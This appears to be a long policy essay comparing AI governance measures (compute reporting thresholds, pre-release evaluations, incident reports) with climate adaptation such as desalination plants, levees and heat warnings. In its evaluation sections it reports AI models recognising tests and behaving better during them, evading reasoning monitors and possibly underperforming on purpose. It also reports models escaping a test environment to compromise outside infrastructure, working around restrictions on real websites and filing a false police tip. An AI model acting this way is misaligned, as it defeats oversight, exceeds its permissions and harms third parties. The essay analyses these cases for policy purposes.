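The climate cases show how people respond to protective measures, and people respond to AI policies too, but AI changes much faster than the climate. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, report that the compute used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, which is at least a thousandfold every five years. The Michigan researchers began their experiment in 2011 and published the final results in 2018. A study of an AI rule that took as long might describe models that nobody uses any more.

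How fast harm spreads also affects whether it makes sense to wait. A city can often raise a sea wall later if the water rises faster than expected. Kolt and colleagues argue that early action on AI may be justified despite poor information, because harm could spread too far for later action to contain it. They compare this with closing borders during a pandemic, which works best before the disease has spread. They also draw on climate policy to argue that rules should change as new information arrives. This should be easier with a reporting form than with a sea wall, because revising a form requires no construction.

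AI policy also deals with far fewer organisations than an irrigation subsidy, which depends on the decisions of thousands of farmers. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so officials can ask each one what a rule costs and watch how it responds, which should make hidden costs easier to find. But officials can't run a randomised experiment with so few companies. They also depend on those companies for most of their information, and each company has the money and motive to influence the rules. Good evidence about whether an AI policy works may therefore be harder to get than it was in Michigan.

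In AI, the hazard itself can also respond to measurement. Farmers changed their behaviour when Kansas subsidised their nozzles, but measuring the aquifer did not change how it behaved. An AI system that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. More testing would then make people more confident without making the system safer, so experience with flood defences may understate the danger of false security in AI.

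## Whether compute reporting stays useful as AI changes

Lawmakers who set a compute threshold, such as requiring reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, are forecasting that dangerous models will still need roughly that much compute. If such models can be trained with less, companies will still file reports, but the reports will miss some dangerous models. The threshold is a form of lock-in to one forecast, and Melbourne's desalination plant shows how hard such a commitment is to judge.

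### Melbourne's desalination plant

In 2007, after a decade of below-average rainfall, the premier of the Australian state of Victoria declared a water crisis, citing climate change and drought. He announced a plant that could produce 150 billion litres of drinking water a year from seawater, about a third of what Melbourne now uses. The Victorian Government's *Victorian Desalination Project costs and payments* puts construction at A$3.5 billion and the maximum cost of the 30-year contract at A$5.7 billion, both at 2009 values. Customers pay a large part of this even when the government orders no water, because the operator earns a monthly fee for keeping the plant ready.

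In *Maladaptation* (2010), Barnett and O'Neill assessed the plant and a related pipeline before either was finished. They proposed five signs of maladaptation: higher greenhouse gas emissions, an unfair burden on vulnerable people, high costs compared with the alternatives, weaker incentives to adapt, and a path that limits later choices. They found all five in Melbourne. Water prices would rise by an estimated 11% a year for several years, which would hurt poor households most, and households that had learned to save water would have less reason to continue. Pumping highly treated wastewater into the reservoirs could have supplied 42% more water than both projects together, at 60% of the cost.

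Then the drought ended. Builders completed the plant in December 2012, but the first ordered water did not reach a reservoir until March 2017, according to Sustainability Matters' *Desalinated water starts flowing in Victoria* (2017). The plant was used heavily for several years, then sat idle again after floods. The state opposition put the cost of an idle year at A$700 million, according to Stock & Land's *Victorian desalinisation plant lies idle for another year*. By January 2026 the plant had delivered 505 billion litres, about a quarter of what it could have produced since completion.

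By then Melbourne needed it again. Melbourne Water's *2026/27 Desalinated Water Order Advice* (2026) reports that the city's reservoirs fell from 90% to 73% full in the year to September 2025, the steepest drop since the drought that had prompted the project. The government placed a record order for 150 billion litres. Over the winter of 2026 the reservoirs gained 106 billion litres, and Eco News' *Melbourne's Annual Water Outlook* (2026) attributes more than a third of the increase to desalination.

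In 2016 the city had paid for the plant for four years and received no water, but in 2026 the plant looks like prudent insurance. Taylor, Western and Langford (2019), in *Why we need to use water desalination plants early*, calculated that running the plant before reservoirs get dangerously low costs about A$250 million less than saving it for emergencies. This supports using a plant the city already has, but it doesn't show that building one was the best choice. The recent drought doesn't settle Barnett and O'Neill's point about wastewater either, because the plant may now be better than nothing and still be much worse than the best option.

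Unlike the plant, which was useless at first and became valuable later, a compute threshold fits the technology best when lawmakers choose it and fits less well as the technology changes.

### What companies would have reported

The US Commerce Department proposed a compute reporting rule in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), under an executive order President Biden had signed the previous October. The rule would have applied to any company or individual in the United States that carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. Training included fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt a finished model. Anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second would also have had to report it. At full speed, such a cluster would pass 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

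A company would have emailed the department's Bureau of Industry and Security four times a year. The bureau would then have sent questions about the company's training plans, its safety test results, and how it protected its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven further quarters. The bureau would have kept the answers confidential.

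Commerce estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting, and expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 of them. If it covered 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one person's time. If an hour costs $200, the whole industry would pay $1 million a year. Reporting is more work than the occasional email that Winter and Bullock describe, because each email leads to a list of questions, but it is still a very small expense for a company that can afford such a training run.

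Industry groups objected to the schedule. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for annual reports. Commerce could have accepted both requests without weakening the rule much, although a company can plan and finish a training run within a year. CCIA also warned that the bureau would have to review a large amount of information quickly, which is a more serious problem because officials can't act on reports they don't have time to read.

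### Three laws and two numbers

| Law | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Treats models above the threshold as posing "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Passed in 2025 |

The Commerce Department had not finished its reporting rule when the executive order behind it was revoked. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. The following February, Casper and colleagues warned that the revocation might stall the rule permanently. One president created the American threshold without Congress, and the next removed it the same way within 15 months. A rule this easy to undo carries little risk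 of lock-in, but it also can't build up the years of records that would make it useful.

The European and Californian laws attach heavier duties, such as risk assessments or published safety plans, to their thresholds. A badly chosen threshold therefore does more harm in these laws than in a rule that only requires developers to report information. It can impose real costs on the developer of a harmless model or leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

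### Why governments count compute

Bommasani and colleagues compare several ways to decide which models a law should cover. The main alternatives can't be measured as early as compute, because a developer can test a model's abilities only after training and measure its effect on society only after release. Compute is also fairly easy to define. The Commerce rule, for example, followed an industry convention that counts multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations.

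Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's compute figure as well, because the company that runs a data centre can see how much computing its customers use. Bommasani and colleagues report widespread "null compliance" with an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them. A compute threshold leaves less room for this, provided someone other than the developer can see the computing records. Casper and colleagues write that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well on their own.

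Commerce also gave reasons for reporting that don't depend on a catastrophe. Makers of military equipment increasingly build AI into their products, so the government wants to know which American companies can produce advanced models, and whether those models are reliable and secure enough for defence. Commerce had a legal motive to emphasise defence, since it was relying on the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial support for the military. But the argument still holds if AI is an ordinary industrial technology.

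### What a fixed threshold misses

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, as researchers find better training methods. Suppose a model today needs 10^26 FLOP of training before it can guide an amateur through a serious cyberattack, and the law requires a report at exactly that point. This table gives the compute needed for the same ability later:

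| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

Even at the slowest rate, after two years a developer can build the same dangerous model with a ninth of the original compute. Developers then don't have to report any such model trained with between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Europe's lower threshold would still cover these models, but after about another month a developer could build one with too little compute to reach it.

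The invented example of a reporting rule gives a rough idea of the effect. In the misuse world, the rule cost 1 and reduced harm by 9. If that benefit shrinks as fast as the compute requirement, it falls to 3 after one year and 1 after two, when it equals the cost. From the third year, the cost slightly exceeds the benefit. In reality the benefit may shrink more slowly, since the companies with the most compute are still likely to reach new abilities first.

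California adopted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP two years after the executive order used the same number. If the compute needed for a given capability fell even threefold a year, California would have needed a threshold of about 1.1 × 10^25 to keep up. But Commerce noted in 2024 that the original number was above all or virtually all models then in use, so its purpose was to identify the next generation of frontier models rather than to mark a known danger. A fixed threshold continues to do that as long as leading companies use more compute each year.

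A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either handle many more models or raise their thresholds.

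*The Closing Window* instead recommends that governments lower a threshold once dangerous models can be trained below it. A government should raise the threshold over time if it wants a short list of the most advanced models, but lower it if it wants to know about every model with a particular dangerous ability, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

A longer list of models is affordable if the rule only requires reports. Commerce's estimate implies 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies, or about $1 million in total at $200 an hour. If each of 306 models took as long, the total would be about 102,000 hours a year, or roughly $20 million, which is still small for the whole industry. Requiring an independent risk assessment for each model would cost much more.

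### Ways around the count

A developer can also stay under a threshold by building on earlier work. Distillation, for example, trains a small model to imitate a larger one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that the small model can keep much of the larger one's performance, so its own training compute is a poor guide to what it can do. Fine-tuning takes even less compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. If someone downloads a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and uses 10^24 FLOP to teach it to find software flaws, the new training run is a hundredth of the Commerce threshold.

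Running a model also takes compute, and users often get better results by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers once may take only 10^24 if the model uses more compute at run time. None of the laws it surveys imposes a duty based on run-time compute. So a model below the threshold may be harmless when used by someone with a small budget but dangerous when used by a criminal group with a large one.

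*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a combined score, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and run-time compute. With equal weights, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 10^15 per answer would score 26 + 15 = 41, and so would one that took 10^24 to train and uses 10^17 per answer. Equal scores are appropriate if the two models are equally capable. But the user often decides how long a model runs, so the combined score loses one of the main advantages of counting compute, which is that the developer can know the result before training.

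*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, similarly warns that compute thresholds could miss high-performing models while burdening open-source projects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls thresholds fixed in law "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

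These criticisms are stronger against laws that treat compute as a measure of danger than against rules that use it to decide whom to ask for information. If dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, officials can learn from reports on those models what models trained with less compute may soon be able to do. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a developer with a ninth of the leader's compute needs two years to reach the leader's current abilities. The government can use that time to repair software or warn hospitals, even if it never identifies that developer.

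Reporting would also settle basic factual questions, such as whether the main model in OpenAI's July 2026 security incident was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and Epoch AI has to estimate it for some models from their benchmark scores.

### Thresholds that regulators can change

The executive order directed the Commerce Department to update its threshold as the technology changed. How well this works depends on how often officials update it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a threshold that an agency resets every year will be off by up to a factor of 3. If a legislature takes five years to change it, the error grows to a factor of 243. If the compute needed falls sixtyfold a year, even annual updates are too slow, because the threshold will be off by a factor of 60 before each one.

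Lowering the compute threshold for reporting burdens more developers, and a smaller share of them are rich companies with legal departments. Lowering it also stops working eventually. *The Closing Window* warns that rules based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Regulators can also use other evidence. The EU AI Act lets them consider a model's test results, energy use and number of business users, among other things, and a scientific panel can alert them to a risky model below 10^25 FLOP. Bommasani and colleagues recommend using compute only as an initial filter, followed by closer scrutiny of the models it catches. False alarms then matter less, because a harmless model can pass the second check and avoid further duties. Dangerous models that the filter misses never reach the second check, so a filter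 needs something like Europe's panel alongside it.

### Duties attached to the developer

Lawmakers could instead regulate companies. Once a company had trained one very large model, it would have to report on all its important models, including small distilled ones and those it used only internally. It could no longer avoid the duty by splitting its work into smaller training runs. It would also know its obligations in advance, without calculating whether each new model qualified.

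Choosing which companies to cover is difficult. Bommasani and colleagues advise against ordinary measures of size, such as the number of employees. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built influential models, and even Anthropic and OpenAI were small by some conventional measures in 2025. A rule based on size could miss such companies and cover a large manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI. SB 53 uses both compute and company size, adding duties for developers that exceed its compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million.

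A better test would measure a company's AI work directly, for example by the total compute it uses for AI research in a year. Several medium-sized training runs would then count together. The Commerce Department's requirement to report large clusters was a step in this direction, because it applied to anyone who had the hardware, regardless of what models they trained on it.

Duties placed on developers still don't cover a small group that downloads an open-weight model and adapts it. Tracking such groups would require much broader surveillance of ordinary computing, so the policy would no longer be a light measure. Stronger defences are a more promising response to this threat than extending the duties to more developers.

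### Compute reporting under the three meanings

In the oldest sense of "no-regret", the rule has to be worth having even if AI proves harmless. It would cost companies about $1 million a year, plus the salaries of the officials who read the reports. In return, it would provide better information for defence planning and, if the reports showed little danger, grounds for rejecting heavier regulation. Compute reporting could plausibly meet this standard, but nobody has measured those benefits, and someone who thinks AI's power is illusory can reasonably expect a small loss.

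Compute reporting fails the stricter test of being better than doing nothing in every scenario. One credible danger is that officials treat an outdated list as complete and don't look for dangerous models below the threshold. Another is that a spy could steal the information, which the Commerce Department itself described as extremely sensitive, and learn where companies keep their computing clusters and how they protect their models. Asking for less detail and storing it securely would reduce this risk but not remove it.

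A no-regret rule must also never be far worse than the best choice. If the best choice in a world with severe AI risk is to strictly limit AI development, reporting alone is far worse. If the government is only choosing how to gather information, reporting comes much closer to the best option, provided that an agency can change the threshold every year, the reporting duty covers a large developer's smaller models, and officials have time to use the reports. A threshold fixed in statute becomes less useful each year, while companies' compliance costs stay the same.

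## Whether evaluations protect or only reassure

An evaluation is supposed to warn people before an AI model does harm. But it could increase the harm if a good result persuades a company to release a model it would otherwise have handled carefully. Flood engineers have long known about a similar problem, the "levee effect".

### What happens behind a levee

Levees stop small floods, so people build homes behind them, and the rare flood that breaks through then does more damage. Dilling and colleagues found this side effect, among others, in their review of no-regret policies, according to Nature Climate Change.

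*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) measured how new levees affect house building. It compared the change in the rate of building after a new levee with the change in areas without levee protection. The levees raised the rate by more than 50%, and the effect weakened over time but partly lasted for decades. Georgic and Klaiber conclude that extra building may cancel part of the benefit of further levees.

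An invented example shows how slowly this can happen. Suppose floods do an average of $2,000 of damage a year to each house on an unprotected plain. A levee stops these floods but fails once a century, doing $150,000 of damage to each house, or $1,500 a year on average. With the levee, a town of 100 houses adds three houses a year instead of two. At first the levee reduces average damage from $200,000 a year to $150,000. The extra building takes 100 years to cancel this advantage, by which time the town has 400 houses instead of 300. The levee has been a good investment for that century, but it has also made the town's worst flood much more damaging, since a single breach would now cost $60 million.

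Flood protection may also lead to more deaths. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* compares two urban and two rural areas along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, which has had a levee on only one bank since the 1960s. Population density grew more in the better-protected areas, and the less protected areas had lower death rates in the 2017 floods. The comparison covers only four areas, so other differences between them could explain the result.

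A survey in Australia found less support for the idea that levees make people careless. *Living behind the Launceston levee* (2022) reports 540 replies from homes and businesses behind the levees of a Tasmanian city. Only 15% of respondents knew how much protection the levees gave, and 63% overestimated it. Fewer than half (41%) said they had flood insurance, and 11% had a written emergency plan. But respondents who overestimated the levees were not significantly less prepared than the others. The survey covered only two kinds of preparation and nobody outside the levees, so it doesn't rule out that levees make people careless.

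Rules can increase risk even if nobody feels safer. Longenecker (2019), in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, found that levees in US cities were associated with more valuable housing at risk. The US government requires flood insurance in some flood zones, but drops this requirement once it accredits the levee that protects them. An official finding that the levee is sound can therefore leave residents without the insurance they would need if it failed.

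Official boundaries may have a similar effect. According to *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, 24% of developed land lies within 250 metres of the official flood plain, even though the flood risk continues beyond its edge. Towns also grow near rivers for other reasons, so the boundary may not have caused all of this building. AI evaluations also use thresholds, and a model just below one may be almost as dangerous as a model just above it.

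### From a feared attack to a release decision

Testers who look for dangerous abilities in AI models begin with a threat model, a description of who might do harm and how, such as someone with no scientific training who wants to grow a virus. The testers ask which step this person would fail at without AI, because help with an easy step changes little. Then they choose tasks that stand in for the hard step. Most of these are written questions or computer exercises, which are cheaper and safer than laboratory work.

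Testers run the model many times, with good instructions and useful tools. They switch off its refusals where they can, because a refusal hides what the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards. They also need a comparison, such as how well people do with only a search engine. The developer should decide beforehand what result would be alarming. If the model reaches that result, the developer can add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model, and otherwise it goes ahead with the release.

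A single success can prove that a model has an ability, but no number of failures can prove that it doesn't. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 200 attempts. Testers who made 100 attempts would have a 61% chance of seeing no successes, while a criminal who made 1,000 would have a 99% chance of at least one. Users may also find better instructions than the testers did, connect the model to new tools or fine-tune it. A good result therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested, with the tools and effort that the testers used.

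### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more realistic evaluation of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone, and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

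The participants worked without guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI did not significantly raise the success rate on any single task either. It came closest on growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group's belief in the models' usefulness fell, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

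This result was valuable because written tests had suggested a greater danger. Leading models already outperformed experts on some biology questions, and a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. A government that relied on the written tests might have restricted these models more than the risk justified. People who think AI risks are exaggerated therefore also have a reason to want good evaluations.

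However, the trial did not show that AI was useless to novices. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but so few people succeeded that the plausible range was 0.24 to 2.62 times. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

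Trials of this kind are also slow and expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions and spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory in total. That is over four times the hours the Commerce Department expected all companies together to spend in a year complying with its compute reporting rule. Two new models came out while the trial was running, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Nobody could repeat such a trial before every release, so companies have to rely mainly on quick tests, with an occasional long trial to check whether the quick ones measure what they are supposed to.

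### Models that recognise tests

A behavioural evaluation is less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and their results. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoting the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when testers were evaluating it. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

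Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 1% of them. If the next version misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises 95% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.25% of them, and the new version will appear four times safer.

Nobody knows how much evaluation results are distorted in practice by models recognising that they are being tested. A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, so testers can compare its behaviour in runs where it shows signs of recognition with its behaviour in runs where it doesn't. That comparison becomes harder if the model learns to hide its reasoning from monitors. Testers can also build tests from records of ordinary use, which should be harder to recognise. Good results lose their value when a model knows it is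 being tested, but bad results are still informative, because a model that misbehaves while it knows people are watching is unlikely to do better when they aren't.

Evaluations of ability are less vulnerable, because a model would have to fail on purpose to distort the result. But a model with the goal of avoiding new restrictions would have a reason to do that.

### The doomed climber

Even a measure that works might make the eventual disaster worse. In *AI safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. At 4 feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. If she gets it, she may die from the greater height instead of breaking a few bones, so the kind thing is to refuse.

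Cappelen and colleagues think AI may be in the same position. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will certainly cause a serious failure, for example one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

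It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to decide which premise to reject. They don't apply the argument to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time.

The first premise is the easiest to doubt, but the argument can hold without it. Suppose the damage from a failure doubles every year, and a safety measure either prevents the failure for good or delays it by two years. A delayed failure does four times the damage. If the size of the failure is all that matters, the measure is worth having only when its chance of preventing the failure is above 75%.

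Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One comes from optimists, who expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that each step towards perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage needs no precision. Even if AI strengthens attack and defence equally, they argue, chance will sometimes favour attack, and a later lapse will be worse than an earlier one.

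Others want to limit the damage from failures. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this can be worthwhile, as with developing antiviral drugs against a known virus. But they think that limiting the damage from a catastrophe faces the same obstacles, and could also postpone failures until AI is more powerful.

The remaining reply is that the first failure is the wrong thing to count. Cappelen and colleagues themselves give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times larger but still saves 2,000 lives. They answer that AI disasters are not a fixed sequence. A small early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one, and a good safety record might attract investment that brings the catastrophe forward. They concede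 that this makes the overall effect complicated to work out.

Two comments on the forum LessWrong, posted under the abstract of Cappelen and colleagues, suggest a better answer to the concern that evaluations backfire by making companies less cautious. One points out that the central proposal of many safety advocates is to pause AI development, which would not encourage companies to continue. An evaluation can work either way, since a bad result may stop a project and a good one may allow it to continue. The other comment observes that companies are rushing ahead even without promising ways to make AI safe. If they will continue with or without evaluations, withholding evaluations gains nothing. So evaluations backfire in the way Cappelen and colleagues describe only if companies would have been more cautious without them.

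Under this definition of failure, people can also learn that a system is unsafe before 10,000 people die, and evaluations are one way to find smaller failures first.

### What companies do after a good result

Good evaluation results could plausibly create false security, leading companies, investors or users to take more risk with AI, but no published study appears to have measured this effect. Cappelen and colleagues offer no data for their suggestion about investment. Frontier developers are few and make these decisions in private, so the lack of evidence is only weak grounds for ruling the effect out.

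Evaluations are meant to let a company take more risk after a good result, such as by releasing a model, but the company may take more risk than the result justifies. A company policy that reduces safeguards whenever a model passes can cause this in the same way as levee accreditation. For example, an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy required stronger security against theft only after an evaluation had placed a model at a higher danger level.

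Suppose a dangerous model would do 40 units of harm if a company released it with precautions and 100 without them. One company doesn't test its models and always takes the precautions. Another tests the model and withholds it if the test reveals the danger, but drops the precautions if the model passes. If the test detects the danger half the time, the second company's expected harm is 50, which is worse than not testing. The test has to detect the danger more than 60% of the time to be an improvement. But if the second company keeps its precautions after a pass, the expected harm with the same test is only 20. Even a poor test then does some good, leaving aside the cost of running it.

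### Tests that harmed outsiders

Testing can also do harm directly. In July 2026, during a test meant to measure risk, OpenAI models left the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Daniel Kokotajlo cites this case when he warns about loss of control.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described less serious cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. But the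 police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic, and a model may find it easier to recognise that it is being tested. Developers can build imitation websites, but a convincing imitation of the internet takes a lot of work, so they have to choose how much realism to give up for safety.

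Levees also harm people outside them, because confining a river raises the water elsewhere. In a model described by UC Davis, the Sny Island levee prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year but can add up to 8 feet of water at Hannibal, Missouri. Up to a third of the homes behind the levee also face a higher risk of damage than they would without it, because a breach would be so destructive.

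Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, used house sales to estimate how levees built by the US Army Corps of Engineers since 1990 changed home values. The levees added $862 million to the value of the homes they protected but took $631 million from the value of homes nearby. About 30% of the levees affected a county other than the one they protected, so a county that helps pay for a levee has little reason to count all the damage.

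AI companies have a similar incentive. The company that runs a test learns from it, while a stranger may be harmed if the model escapes. The known harm from testing is small compared with what evaluations are meant to prevent, and better isolation should reduce it further. But it happened during ordinary work, so even people who see AI as a normal technology have to take it into account.

### Tests tied to release

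Developers usually evaluate a model shortly before they release it, and lawmakers find it convenient to attach new duties to the same moment. Staff then have a strong reason to finish quickly any test that is holding up the release. The test may also come too late, since employees may have used the model inside the company for months by then, and a thief could already have stolen it.

Someone who mainly fears misuse will care most about evaluating models before release, because that is when most criminals gain access, while someone who fears loss of control will worry more about internal use, where an AI system may write the company's code and help train its successor. A test tied to release may even encourage a company to withhold its best model and keep using it internally.

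Requiring an evaluation before any internal use would close this gap but make the tests more rushed. Companies also train many versions of a model, so it would be hard to decide which ones needed a test. A more practical rule would require companies to evaluate the most capable system they use at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months, whether or not it was public. Staff could plan for these dates, and a late test wouldn't delay a product.

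With this schedule, the results for one model serve as evidence about the next few. This is reasonable if progress is gradual and the safeguards have enough margin to also be adequate for any model the company is likely to train in the next six months. If AI began to improve much faster, the margin would disappear sooner and evaluations would have to be more frequent. Dario Amodei has proposed a wait before a new model may help develop the next one, which would also give evaluators time to examine internal systems.

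### Secret standards

The US government has a framework for testing models but has published almost nothing about it. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes it as a secret system for evaluating which frontier models companies can release. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, asked for the records and sued to get them. In September 2026 the government handed over 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. They revealed little more than the names of two officials taking part in the discussions.

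Some secrecy is sensible, because developers who know the test questions can train a model to answer them, and a detailed threat model could give an attacker ideas. But the government could publish who makes the decision, which kinds of harm it tests for, what happens after a bad result and how a company can appeal, without revealing the questions.

This much secrecy makes the framework hard to defend under any worldview. People who fear overregulation can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that this kind of secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". People who fear catastrophe can't tell whether the tests are demanding enough to catch a dangerous model. The public may get a false sense of security from assuming that any model on sale has passed a serious examination.

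### How much a pass should change

Evaluations do some good even if AI never threatens many people. They reveal ordinary faults, and a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues can give governments grounds to avoid or remove unnecessary restrictions. Most computer-based tests cost little compared with training a frontier model, although large human trials are expensive. Evaluations can plausibly meet the oldest standard for a no-regret measure, which requires only that the measure be worth having if the hazard never comes.

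Part of that benefit depends on relaxing precautions after good results. If AI is dangerous and the result is wrong, relaxing them does harm. A rule that a pass must never weaken other safeguards would bring evaluations much closer to the strict standard of doing better than inaction in every scenario. But it would make them less useful if AI is harmless. Evaluations as companies and the US government now run them fail that standard, because a pass can lead to fewer safeguards, a model that recognises tests can earn a pass it doesn't deserve, and the tests themselves have harmed outsiders.

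Whether evaluations meet the standard of never being far worse than the best choice depends on what a bad result can trigger. If the risks are severe, an evaluation that produces only a published score is far worse than strict limits. One that can halt both release and internal use comes closer to the standard, because it can impose those limits when the danger appears. Evaluations are low-regret if they have this power, run on a regular schedule in isolated environments, and follow published rules. Companies could still relax precautions gradually. Passing a quick test would not be enough to relax any, but several realistic trials of current models could justify removing one restriction at a time, starting with those easiest to restore.

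## Whether incident reports and public disclosure lead to action

An incident report protects people only if a reader acts on it. The same is true of storm and heat warnings, which have perhaps the best reputation of any climate adaptation measure. Researchers have studied these warnings for decades and found that some save many lives while others make no measurable difference.

### When warnings save lives

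In November 1970 the Bhola cyclone killed an estimated 300,000 people in coastal Bangladesh. Cyclone Gorky killed about 139,000 in April 1991, according to *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people*, and Cyclone Sidr killed a few thousand in 2007. *Lived-Experience of Women’s Well-Being in the Cyclone Shelters of Coastal Bangladesh* attributes the lower death rates in recent cyclones to shelters and preparedness campaigns, which made people more likely to evacuate.

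Warnings alone can't explain the fall. The government began its early warning system after the 1970 cyclone, and its meteorologists have issued detailed bulletins since the 1980s, according to *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing*. Gorky still killed more than 100,000 people. It was a stronger storm than Bhola, but warnings are also little use to people who have nowhere safe to go or can't leave. Women made up 93% of the dead in 1991 and almost 83% in 2007. Many women evacuated late because their communities expected them to stay indoors, look after children and older people, and keep away from men outside the family.

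Heat alerts allow a cleaner test because the US National Weather Service bases them on forecasts. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, so some hot days get an alert and others just as hot don't. Weinberger and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of National Weather Service heat alerts in preventing mortality*, compared such days in 20 US cities between 2001 and 2006. They found no overall reduction in deaths, and Philadelphia was the only city with a reduction, according to *Heat alerts and emergency department utilization*. Their later study of Americans aged 65 and over also found no reduction in deaths, but it did find more hospital admissions for heat stroke, perhaps because alerts persuaded some people to seek care.

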